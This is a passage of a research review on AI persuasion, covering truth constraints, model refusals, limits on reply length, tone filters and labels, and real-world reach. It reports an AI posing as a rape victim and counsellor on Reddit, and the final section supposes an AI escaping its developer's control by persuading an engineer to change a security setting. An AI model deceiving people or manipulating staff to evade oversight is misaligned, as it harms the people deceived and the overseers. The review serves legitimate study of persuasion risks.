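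The experiments have other weaknesses as evidence about a truth constraint. The researchers recruited participants for each study separately, so they didn't randomly assign people to a model with or without the constraint. Participants in Study 3 were also about 11 years younger on average than those in the first two studies. The Study 3 prompt both added the constraint and withdrew the permission to invent evidence, and a model with neither instruction might have produced results somewhere in between. About one claim in 17 was still false under the constraint, so not all of the remaining effect came from true statements.

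No one in these experiments told the model to avoid emotional language, either. The experiments show how persuasive accurate arguments can be, but a model limited to both accurate claims and a neutral tone might have been somewhat less persuasive.

### Can people detect or undo the damage?

Participants in the first study had little sense that they were being misled. They rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it argued for the conspiracy theory than when it argued against it (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), and said it gave them more new information. They rated it about equally unbiased in both cases. Their trust in AI rose either way, but more when the AI had argued for the theory. One reason may be that people had chosen theories they already found partly believable, so an AI that supported the theory was agreeing with them.

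The preference may not be general. Costello and colleagues pooled conversations from all four studies, counting only those in which the AI had followed its instructions, and found that participants had rated the debunking AI slightly higher.

Scepticism seemed to offer some protection. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Political views, religion and age made no reliable difference. Frequent users may have learned to discount what chatbots tell them, much as the players in Jin and colleagues' game became more sceptical with feedback. But people who use AI often may also differ in other ways.

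Corrections more than reversed the rise in belief. After the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have used false information. A second AI then rebutted the false claims one by one. In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In Study 2, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below.

This is encouraging, but few real corrections would be so thorough. The second AI had the full transcript and the first AI's instructions, and it began the correction minutes later. People misled in ordinary life may never find out. Paltering is also harder for a fact-checker to correct because there is no false statement to retract. A correction of the Elm Road claim would have to supply the missing ten years.

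### Newer models that refuse and models that don't

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was already an old model when the researchers tested the truth constraint on it. In Study 4, Costello and colleagues tested four newer models with 1,272 participants. They gave all four models permission to invent evidence instead of imposing a truth constraint, and they left the developers' safeguards in place.

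| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory as told | False claims when told to argue for the theory | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which the researchers told it to argue in favour, and openly refused in another 15.6%. People who talked to it came to believe the theory less. A company can therefore build a capable model that mostly won't promote a conspiracy theory, even with explicit permission to lie, though the other three models show that companies don't always do so.

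This kind of refusal goes further than a truth constraint because it covers the conclusion as well as individual false claims. It works when the conclusion is clearly false, but a model has no such reason to refuse to argue for or against a 20 mph limit, where either side could reasonably be right.

Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief at least as much as Gemini 3 Pro, though the share of its claims that were false was less than half as large. This fits the idea that falsehoods are not the main source of persuasive power, although the models differ in many other ways.

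Nobody has yet run the truth-constrained experiment with models like these. A more capable model might find more true facts that support a false theory, so the constraint might reduce its influence less. It might also recognise more often that an honest account of the evidence doesn't support the theory, and decline to argue for it. The results for GPT-4o don't show which effect would be larger.

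### Does lying help an AI persuade?

The political experiments provide much more evidence about false claims. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web access rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers. The average score was 77, and 81% of the claims scored above 50.

The conditions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The information prompt produced the most checkable claims, but it reduced the share that were accurate from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

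Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalisation would shift attitudes by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

Other results in the same study count against concluding from these figures that the models persuaded people by lying. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-source model, to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. Its effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The test was fairly weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

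Across all the conditions, among models that made the same total number of claims, those that made more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. Training a model to imitate successful conversations made it 4.9 percentage points more accurate without significantly changing its persuasiveness. So a model that makes many claims may also make more mistakes, but the mistakes themselves may not help it persuade.

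In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims also left people feeling they had learned a lot, as much as accurate ones did.

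If true and false claims persuade equally well, an AI with enough true claims to replace the false ones can stop lying and remain almost as persuasive. This probably explains why the truth constraint weakened GPT-4o's case for conspiracy theories, while lying didn't help Llama on politics. Advocates and opponents of a lower speed limit both have plenty of accurate evidence to choose from, but someone arguing that the moon landings were fake has much less.

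### Does truthful argument favour true conclusions?

Supporters of truthful AI persuasion can reply that it ought to do more good than harm. There is usually more true evidence for a true conclusion than for a false one, so a system that must be accurate should argue better for the truth. People who talk to it should also learn from it. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that persuasive AI could leave citizens better informed. They add that it can only be fairly compared with the persuasion people would otherwise encounter, and much of today's political advocacy is selective or misleading. In their experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

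Costello and colleagues provide good evidence for this view. Their truth constraint cut the AI's ability to promote conspiracy theories by more than half but barely reduced its ability to debunk them. Even in Study 1, where the AI could lie when arguing either side, very large shifts in belief were more often toward the truth. Belief moved by 40 points or more for 16% of people who heard arguments against the theory, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

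The advantage was larger for what people were willing to say in public. In Study 4, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. When the researchers told the AI to argue for the theory, the proportion who would post in support rose by less than 9 points with Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none of those increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory instead, the proportion fell by 20.8 points. People may be more careful about claims that could embarrass them. Nobody published the posts, so the difference in real posting might be smaller or larger.

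However, conspiracy theories suit this argument unusually well, because nearly all of the participants' theories were false and had little true evidence to support them. The advantage should shrink as the evidence becomes more balanced. With ten studies on each side of the Mill Road question, a truthful chatbot could argue equally well for either answer.

A reader can also learn true facts and end up with a less accurate belief. The reader who saw five favourable studies learned five true things, but her estimate moved from 50%, which was the right answer, to 97%. A quiz about those studies would show that the chatbot had informed her, but it would not detect the error in her estimate.

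Selection does less harm when the persuader is right. If fifteen of the twenty studies were favourable, the full evidence would justify odds of 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. A reader who started at 50% and saw only five of the favourable ones would end up at 97%, much closer to the correct answer. Whether selective but truthful persuasion helps people therefore depends heavily on how the persuader chooses its conclusion. A system that weighs the evidence first and then argues for the better-supported side will usually improve its readers' beliefs, while one that argues for whatever its operator has paid for will do so only when the operator happens to be right.

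Unlike the reader of a leaflet, someone talking to a chatbot can protect herself by asking how many studies exist and what the unfavourable ones found. If the chatbot had to answer fully and truthfully, she would be in nearly the same position as Milgrom's buyer, who can tell when the salesman is withholding something. But she would have to think of asking, and many players in Jin and colleagues' experiment took too little account of what they hadn't been shown.

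## How far does a narrower channel limit a more capable system?

In a 2026 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made AI clearly less persuasive with a restriction unrelated to tone: it had to write as briefly and as slowly as a human typist.

### A limit on length and speed

Without restrictions, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and responded in under a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. For the restricted version, the researchers delayed each reply by about 92 seconds and told the models to keep their messages short.

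The delay was easy to enforce, but the models followed the length instruction only loosely. So the researchers gave each model a new target every day, based on what it had written so far:

new target = (desired average − share of replies collected × average so far) ÷ (1 − share of replies collected)

If the first 40% of a model's replies average 60 words and the desired overall average is 51, the new target for the rest is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words. The replies ended up averaging 55 words.

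The restricted AI shifted attitudes by 4.2 points less than the unrestricted AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5), a reduction of about 30%. It tied with the coached debaters, the most persuasive human group, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

That loss is small compared with the amount of text removed. Multiplying the average reply length by the average number of turns gives roughly 1,900 words per conversation for the unrestricted AI and 350 for the restricted one, a cut of over 80%. The number of fact-checkable claims fell less steeply, from about 37 to 12, because the restricted AI made about one claim every 29 words, compared with one every 52 words for the unrestricted AI.

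The limit seems to have mainly reduced the information participants received. Their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell nearly twice as far as their ratings of how well it understood them. They also rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human-like.

However, length, speed and the number of claims changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Fewer claims may have weakened the case, or the long waits may have given people time to think of objections. An experiment with short, fast replies and long, slow ones could separate these explanations. This matters in practice because most users would accept a 55-word reply more readily than a 90-second wait.

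Limiting the length of each message also does little if the conversation can go on. The experiment stopped after ten turns, but a chatbot at home has no such cutoff. A chatbot limited to 55 words per reply would need about 35 replies to deliver the 1,900 words of an unrestricted conversation. With a 92-second delay before each reply, that would take nearly an hour, so the delay would put off most users even if the length limit did not.

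Tighter limits might not remove the effect either. The deep canvassing prompt in the 2025 experiments produced very few claims but still shifted attitudes by nearly 7 points. The models and issues were different, so this is only a rough guide to how much of the effect would remain under a tighter limit.

### Choosing among the replies that remain

A style rule restricts a system much less than a length limit does. A chatbot that may not write "I care about you both" can still write dozens of other things about Mill Road and send whichever is most likely to persuade.

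Hackenburg and colleagues tested this kind of selection in 2025. At each turn, a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained to score replies, chose the best of at least 12 candidates, or of 20 in the final experiment. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations, cut off at different points. From each partial conversation, it learned to predict how far the person's attitude would eventually move, what they would write next and how they would rate the conversation.

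Selection added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of open-source models, from a baseline of 7.3. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Selection added only 0.63 points on average to models that companies had already trained for general use, from a baseline of 9.8. It made no measurable difference to these models in one experiment (−0.08) and added 0.80 points in the other.

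The researchers suggest that the company models' replies were too similar for selection to help much. They also think their method understates what selection could do, because all the candidates at a given turn followed the same persuasive strategy. A system that could choose between a statistic, a story and a question would have more varied replies to select from.

An idealised calculation shows how much a tone rule might reduce such a system's persuasiveness. In it, the persuasive effects of possible replies follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the system can predict each effect perfectly. On average, the best of 20 replies then lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If a tone filter removes half of the replies regardless of how persuasive they are, the best of the remaining ten lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average, a reduction of only 0.33.

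Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, provide figures that turn this into percentage points. They tested 720 short political messages by 24 language models on 25,982 Americans. The average message shifted attitudes by 5.77 points, and the standard deviation between messages was 3.42 points after allowing for differences between models and issues. So:

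- best of 20: 5.77 + 1.87 × 3.42 = 12.2 points
- best of 10: 5.77 + 1.54 × 3.42 = 11.0 points

The filter reduces the effect by about 1.1 points (the rounded totals differ by 1.2), but choosing well among the ten permitted messages still nearly doubles the average effect.

The cost of losing half the options also shrinks as the number of options grows:

| Replies before the filter | Best reply, in standard deviations above the mean | Best reply after losing half | Loss |
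|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.54 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.25 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.04 | 0.20 |

A system could avoid the loss by writing 40 replies instead of 20, so that 20 pass the filter. It could also rewrite a forbidden reply in neutral words and keep the argument.

Real systems fall far short of perfect prediction. With perfect prediction, choosing from 20 replies would add 6.4 points, but the actual gain for company models in the final 2025 experiment was 0.80. Weaker prediction makes selection less dangerous, but it also makes the filter less useful. If the filter removed about 18% of the gain, as it does with perfect prediction, it would reduce the 0.80 points by only 0.14.

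The calculation fails if the forbidden replies are the most persuasive ones. In the extreme case, the filter removes the 10 best of the 20 replies, and the best one left is slightly below average, at about 5.6 points. The filter then lowers the best available score by 6.6 points instead of 1.1.

For political messages, the evidence suggests that requiring plain, unemotional text would reduce persuasion relatively little. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues scored their messages for emotional and moral language, neither reliably predicted how persuasive a model was. The rule may limit persuasion much more in other tasks. For a companion app designed to keep a lonely user from logging off, the most effective replies may be the affectionate ones that the rule forbids.

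### Free text, a menu or a single word

Designers could narrow the channel much further by deciding in advance which answers a system may give. Even if only two words would be suitable at each position in a 55-word message, the system could write 2⁵⁵ different messages, or about 36 quadrillion. A tone rule that eliminated 99.9% of them would leave 36 trillion. A fixed menu leaves far fewer:

| Format | Possible answers | An answer about the 20 mph limit | What the user loses |
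|---|---|---|---|
| 55 words of free text | More than 36 quadrillion | An explanation with stopping distances | Longer explanations |
| Menu of ten | 10 | "Injuries would fall by 20% to 30%" | Reasons, sources and any answer not on the menu |
| Yes or no | 2 | "Yes, injuries would fall" | All of those, and any idea of how large the effect is |

A system limited to a menu can't give thirty statistics, so it loses what seems to be the main source of AI's advantage over human experts. It also can't draft a letter to the council or explain a medical diagnosis. Menus work for some narrow jobs. Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, give the example of bank loan officers, who may investigate a borrower at length but must report the result as one of a few grades. One survey they cite found that the largest American banks typically used five grades for loans in good standing.

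Limiting the number of answers does not necessarily limit influence, though. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example doubled the conviction rate with two possible reports, one incriminating the defendant and one clearing him, and free text would not have raised the rate further. Aybas and Turkel note that in this kind of model, a persuader never needs more messages than the other person has actions to choose from. A yes or no is therefore enough for a decision between two options, such as voting for or against the speed limit.

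More answers help when there are more options. Suppose the town is considering ten road schemes, and residents initially think each has a 10% chance of being the best. A resident will back a scheme only if they think it has at least a 50% chance of being the best. The chatbot works for a contractor who profits equally from any scheme. As in the prosecutor's case, residents know the rule the chatbot uses to choose its answers.

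When the chatbot is limited to two possible answers, it can recommend scheme A or nothing. It recommends A in the 10% of all cases where A is the best scheme, and in another 10% of all cases where it isn't. A resident who hears "A" knows that the recommendation is right half the time, and backs it. The contractor gets a scheme 20% of the time.

Each extra answer lets the chatbot recommend another scheme in the same way:

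| Possible answers | How often residents back a scheme |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 5 or more | 100% |

With five answers, the chatbot can recommend one of five schemes every time, without having to answer "none", and be right in half the cases. A menu of ten answers would be no safer than free text here, because five already give the contractor everything it wants.

Aybas and Turkel prove that if a persuader has k answers, one more can increase what it achieves by at most 2/(k − 1) of the current amount. A third answer could triple its success, but an eleventh could add at most 22%. In the example, going from four answers to five reaches this limit, because it raises success by two thirds, from 60% to 100%.

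*Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2016) finds that capping the number of signals can greatly reduce what a persuader achieves in some situations, including a model of a seller setting prices. It also proves that even a roughly optimal set of signals can be extremely hard to compute. A small set of signals may therefore limit a persuader who has to distinguish many situations, but it does little to limit one who wants a single yes.

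The models assume that the persuader commits to a rule for choosing its answers and that people know the rule and draw the right conclusions. Real users don't know the rule, and many would give little weight to a bare "yes" from a chatbot with unknown motives. Free text persuades them partly because it gives reasons. But a system with a long record of good answers might persuade people without giving reasons, and they would then have no reasoning to check when an answer was bad.

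There is little experimental evidence on narrow formats. The closest comparison is between a conversation and a single message of about 200 words. In the 2025 experiments, the message had about two thirds of the conversation's effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive and personally tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than one generic message. Its experiments were smaller, so they may have missed a modest advantage for conversation. If either result holds, a chatbot limited to single messages could still persuade people.

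### Do more capable models persuade more through the same text?

A restriction that works today might fail if later models can persuade more with the same number of words. So far, larger models have been only slightly more persuasive in short messages. In the 2024 experiment, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the leading models at the time, were barely more persuasive than models less than a tenth of their size. None of the 24 models wrote messages that were significantly more persuasive than those written by human researchers.

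Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to write coherently, stay on topic and argue for their assigned side. Once the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer made a significant difference to persuasiveness. The leading models already had perfect scores on these basics, so they had no room to improve on them. According to Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, the best-fitting curve suggests that models ten times larger would gain less than 1 point.

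Conversations seem to offer more room for improvement. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared models by compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Each tenfold increase in compute went with a gain of 1.59 points (confidence interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among open-source models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, the gain was 1.83 points.

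Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, there was no reliable trend (0.32 points, from −1.18 to 1.85). Post-training, which is the training a company does after the initial stage, seems to matter more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted attitudes by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although both were probably much larger. Its 3.5-point lead over the August 2024 version is more than the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

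These figures allow a rough guess about how long a limit on length and speed would keep working. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a model would need about 440 times as much to recover the 4.2 points the limit removed. Better post-training could recover most of those points without more compute. Both estimates assume the gains would also appear in short, slow replies, which nobody has tested.

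There is some reason to doubt that assumption. When prompted to persuade with information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, so part of its advantage may have come from saying more. A rule about tone would not prevent that kind of improvement, though a length limit would.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models released in late 2025 were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, whereas earlier models had been about as persuasive as the ads. In an experiment that began shortly before the newer models came out, the information prompt helped some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, but had no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade. A regulation designed around the strategy that worked best for one set of models might therefore fit others poorly.

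More capable models may also be better at following a style rule while staying persuasive. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a study in which larger models were better than the smallest one at following instructions to adjust how persuasive their language was. If told to drop all emotion, a stronger model could change only the wording, where a weaker one might also lose part of its argument.

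### Is there a ceiling?

No experiment has tested a system far more capable than today's, so claims about one rest on argument. One argument for a ceiling is that human psychology limits how far anyone can be persuaded, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite theories of communication that propose hard limits of this kind. For example, a resident who has driven along Mill Road for thirty years may not change her mind about it, however good the message is.

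Some results fit this view. Selecting the best reply helped the less persuasive open-source models much more than it helped the company models, and each additional claim seems to matter less than the one before. But these patterns have other explanations, such as the similarity of the company models' replies.

The 2024 study estimated a ceiling of about 12 points for single messages, but only for models not trained to persuade. It measured the average persuasiveness of each model's messages. Individual messages varied widely, so even with single messages, a more capable system might persuade more by recognising in advance which of its messages would work. In the idealised calculation, a system choosing from 20 ordinary messages would already reach 12 points.

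The conversation experiments don't suggest that models had reached a limit either. In these text conversations, people who initially disagreed with the policy moved by 26.1 points under the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, compared with 15.2 in the average condition.

A low limit on how far people can be persuaded would be reassuring about persuasion in general, but it would not make restricting a system to plain, unemotional text more useful. If such text could already bring people close to that limit, removing voice or emotional appeals would achieve little. If the limit is high, a more capable system may have many ways to approach it in plain text.

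### Telling readers that a machine wrote it

Labelling text as AI-written is a less restrictive proposal. It leaves the system free to write anything but gives the reader a reason to be cautious.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The message for each policy was the same in all three groups.

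The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label (confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so the lack of a significant difference was not because people ignored the label. The AI label also had no significant effect on how accurate people judged the message to be or whether they would share it.

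The experiment could have missed a small effect. Among participants who believed the label, the difference between the AI and human labels was 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older people also responded 3.13 points less to the AI label than to the human one. The researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views and ran the experiment in July 2024, when people had less experience of AI.

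Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labeling messages as AI-written did little to reduce their persuasiveness because the messages relied on evidence and logic, which people may find credible whoever wrote them. They expect labels to reduce persuasion more when AI messages sound personal and human. If they are right, labels would be least effective on the plain, factual text that the proposed restriction allows.

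Labels seem to work better on images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels reduced belief in the claims implied by AI-generated images by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A text-only rule would remove those images anyway.

Some studies of health messages have found that believing the author is an AI does reduce persuasion. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made accurate corrections of false health claims less persuasive, although strong arguments partly made up for it. In another study in the review, with 554 participants, talking to a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, and the reduction was larger when people thought they were talking to a human. People may care more about who is speaking when the subject is their health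 than when it is the pay of student athletes.

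## Does persuasion in experiments amount to a catastrophic risk?

Experiments on AI persuasion usually begin with people who have agreed to talk, often for money. A chatbot campaigning for a 20 mph limit on Mill Road would first have to get residents to reply, and most people ignore text messages from strangers. Even an AI that argues better than champion debaters could have little effect if few people outside experiments have such conversations.

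The experiments also measured fairly small outcomes, such as opinions about policies, signatures on petitions and gifts of up to £1. A catastrophe, such as a small group taking permanent control of a country or people losing control of AI systems, would be far larger and harder to reverse.

### Effects outside experiments

Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and they aren't. For example, campaigns in the US midterm elections of November 2026 spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. If the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

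This makes an enormous effect unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. Polls can be wrong by four points for many reasons, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Advertisements are also one-way messages, while AI has been most persuasive in conversation.

Tadepalli's other main example is covert propaganda from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on such operations covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But the company could only report operations it had caught, and a successful one might be harder to spot. OpenAI's reports began in 2024, before most of the models that have beaten expert persuaders existed.

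Linch gives this kind of evidence more weight than the experiments. Linch's best guess is that AI is between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships, holding attention and spreading new ideologies. By that definition, a system can beat every human tested in a 15-minute typed discussion of policy and still be mediocre at persuasion overall. Linch is moderately uncertain about this view, partly because the real-world evidence is largely an absence of observed effects.

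### How many people will talk to a persuasive AI?

For Simon, persuasiveness is the "easy" part, and getting someone's attention is the hard one. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, build their analysis on the same distinction. A person must first receive a message and can only then accept it, so:

average shift across the electorate = share of people who have the conversation × average shift among those people

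Most experiments measure only how much a chatbot persuades the people who talk to it. Chen and colleagues also measured how many people choose to talk to one. In two experiments with more than 10,000 people, they found that chatbots using 2024 and early 2025 models were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates and real campaign advertisements. They then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. One version offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 wrote at least one statement and 73 wrote at least two.

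Political campaigns have since tried this on a much larger scale. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes AI agents that text voters using campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. Wisconsin Public Radio reports on one that supported Chris Taylor in a state Supreme Court race by texting voters its operators had identified as undecided. WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* gives figures from Vector Political, which specialises in AI texting.

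| Method | Number contacted | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement offering $1 | 8,253 people | 73 conversations with at least two statements | 0.9% |
| Texts in the Wisconsin court race | More than 1.1 million voters | More than 10,000 replies | About 0.9% |
| Vector Political's texts in 2026 | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | 0.8% to 1.2% |

All three figures are close to 1%, although they measure different things. A partner at Vector Political told reporters that 5% to 10% of people respond. That may be consistent with the firm's totals if it texts the same person several times, or if it doesn't count a single reply as a conversation.

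Outside experiments, far fewer people talk for as long as participants do. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of voters responded and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most about one voter in 300. The Vector Political partner gave the same range for people who exchanged ten or more texts, which is much less demanding than staying engaged for an hour.

Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per extra vote, compared with $100 for video advertisements. Simon cites nearly the same figures as a sign that persuasion is now very cheap. However, the comparison depends heavily on how much of each effect is assumed to remain outside the experiment. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would remain in the real world. The experts' median answer was 14%, but Chen and colleagues used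 the lowest answer, 1%. For chatbots, they assumed that the whole effect would remain.

At 5 cents per view and a lasting effect of 5 percentage points in the experiment, the cost of an extra vote through advertising is:

- if 1% of the effect remains: $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100
- if 14% of the effect remains: $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.14) = about $7

Based on the experts' median answer, advertisements would be much cheaper than chatbots. Chatbots might also cost more than estimated, because the people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the paid participants did.

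The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Suppose a chatbot persuades Mill Road residents three times as well as a leaflet, but only 1% of households talk to it, while 90% glance at the leaflet. The leaflet then has 30 times as much total influence.

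Better models alone would not change this. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news even when AI is everywhere, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce.

### How long does the effect last?

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people who had talked to AI or to human experts in their experiments. Of those in the attitude experiments, 2,782 rated the same policies again, a median of ten months after the conversation.

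| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect at follow-up | Confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

At the follow-up, about a seventh of AI's persuasive effect remained, while the humans' effect was no longer detectable. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but AI's lead remained when they adjusted for differences in who came back.

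With the participation figures, these results give a rough estimate of what a campaign could achieve. If 1% of an electorate has a persuasive conversation with an AI, the average shift across everyone is:

- straight away: 0.01 × 12.9 = about 0.13 points out of 100
- ten months later: 0.01 × 1.9 = about 0.02 points

Even this is probably generous, because it assumes that voters who answer an unexpected text talk for as long, and respond as strongly, as paid volunteers. Chen and colleagues found that support for the policy was still about 5 percentage points higher after five weeks. If 10,000 people in an electorate of one million had that conversation, the campaign would gain about 500 supporters. That could decide an extremely close race if the other side didn't also have a chatbot.

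Persuasive effects fade at different speeds in different experiments. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot's effect on a broader measure of attitudes to immigration was 57% of its initial size after five weeks. Linch notes that the 2024 conversations about conspiracy theories reduced belief by 20%, and that this reduction lasted at least two months. The topics and models differ too much to say exactly how fast persuasion wears off, but several weeks is long enough to matter before an election.

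Some decisions also outlast the belief that led to them. A resident who votes for the speed limit on Thursday can't withdraw the vote when her enthusiasm fades, and a person who transfers her savings or hands over a password can't undo that either. The follow-up measured the effect of only a single experiment, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

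### Do experiments understate what AI could do?

Researchers usually give the AI one conversation and don't let it threaten people or pursue them for months. A persuader outside the laboratory might not have these limits. Burtell and Woodside point out that AI doesn't get tired and has no reputation to protect in the way a person does. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may have to wait months for the next appointment, while an AI could raise the subject every day and adjust its approach using what had worked on all its other patients.

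In an experiment that went beyond the usual limits, researchers in Zurich secretly posted arguments by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The users had not consented to take part. According to Linch, the researchers' accounts were at the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing people's minds.

The model lied about its identity, posing as a rape victim, as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The people who replied did not know they were talking to an AI or taking part in research, and some may have confided in what they took to be a fellow victim. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash. Linch considers it unethical but unusually realistic, because someone using AI to seize power or defraud people would also lie.

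Linch contrasts this result with a test by OpenAI, in which GPT-4o's arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile of human ones, and suggests that ordinary tests miss some of what a model can do. But OpenAI paid people to rate how good the arguments were, while the Zurich researchers measured whether forum users changed their minds. Chen and colleagues warn that the messages people rate as persuasive are often not the ones that change minds, so the two results could differ because they measure different things. The forum itself could also explain some of the gap, since its users had asked others to change their minds and many of the competing human comments were probably casual.

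The study can't show how much of the AI's success came from its arguments and how much from the identities it invented. The AI presented both in writing, so a text-only rule would have allowed both, but a ban on personas would have prohibited the invented identities.

The sceptics' figures on participation are also incomplete, because they describe people whom a campaign tried to reach, and many people now bring their own questions to a chatbot. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds political content in 3% to 4% of the conversations in two large collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat. Most of these users were seeking help with a task rather than expressing a view.

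Questions about how to vote are rarer. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* cites an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for a recommendation on how to vote. These shares are small, but the total number of conversations is very large. Every 100 million would include about 510,000 about elections and 10,000 requests for a voting recommendation, without anyone paying for an advertisement.

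NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that found chatbots frequently citing old YouTube interviews and recommended that campaigns publish clear pages on each issue for chatbots to draw on. An outside group may therefore be able to influence a chatbot's answers without controlling the model. The effect on voters could still be modest, because people who raise politics with a chatbot are likely to be politically engaged already, and such people are usually the hardest to persuade.

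### Persuading a few well-placed people

Average effects across an electorate are weak evidence about a plan that requires persuading only one or a few people. An AI trying to escape its developer's control might need a single engineer to change a security setting. Someone planning a coup might need a few officers to follow an order. The low response rates don't apply if these people already use the AI at work, and an effect that fades within months would still last long enough for the plan to work.

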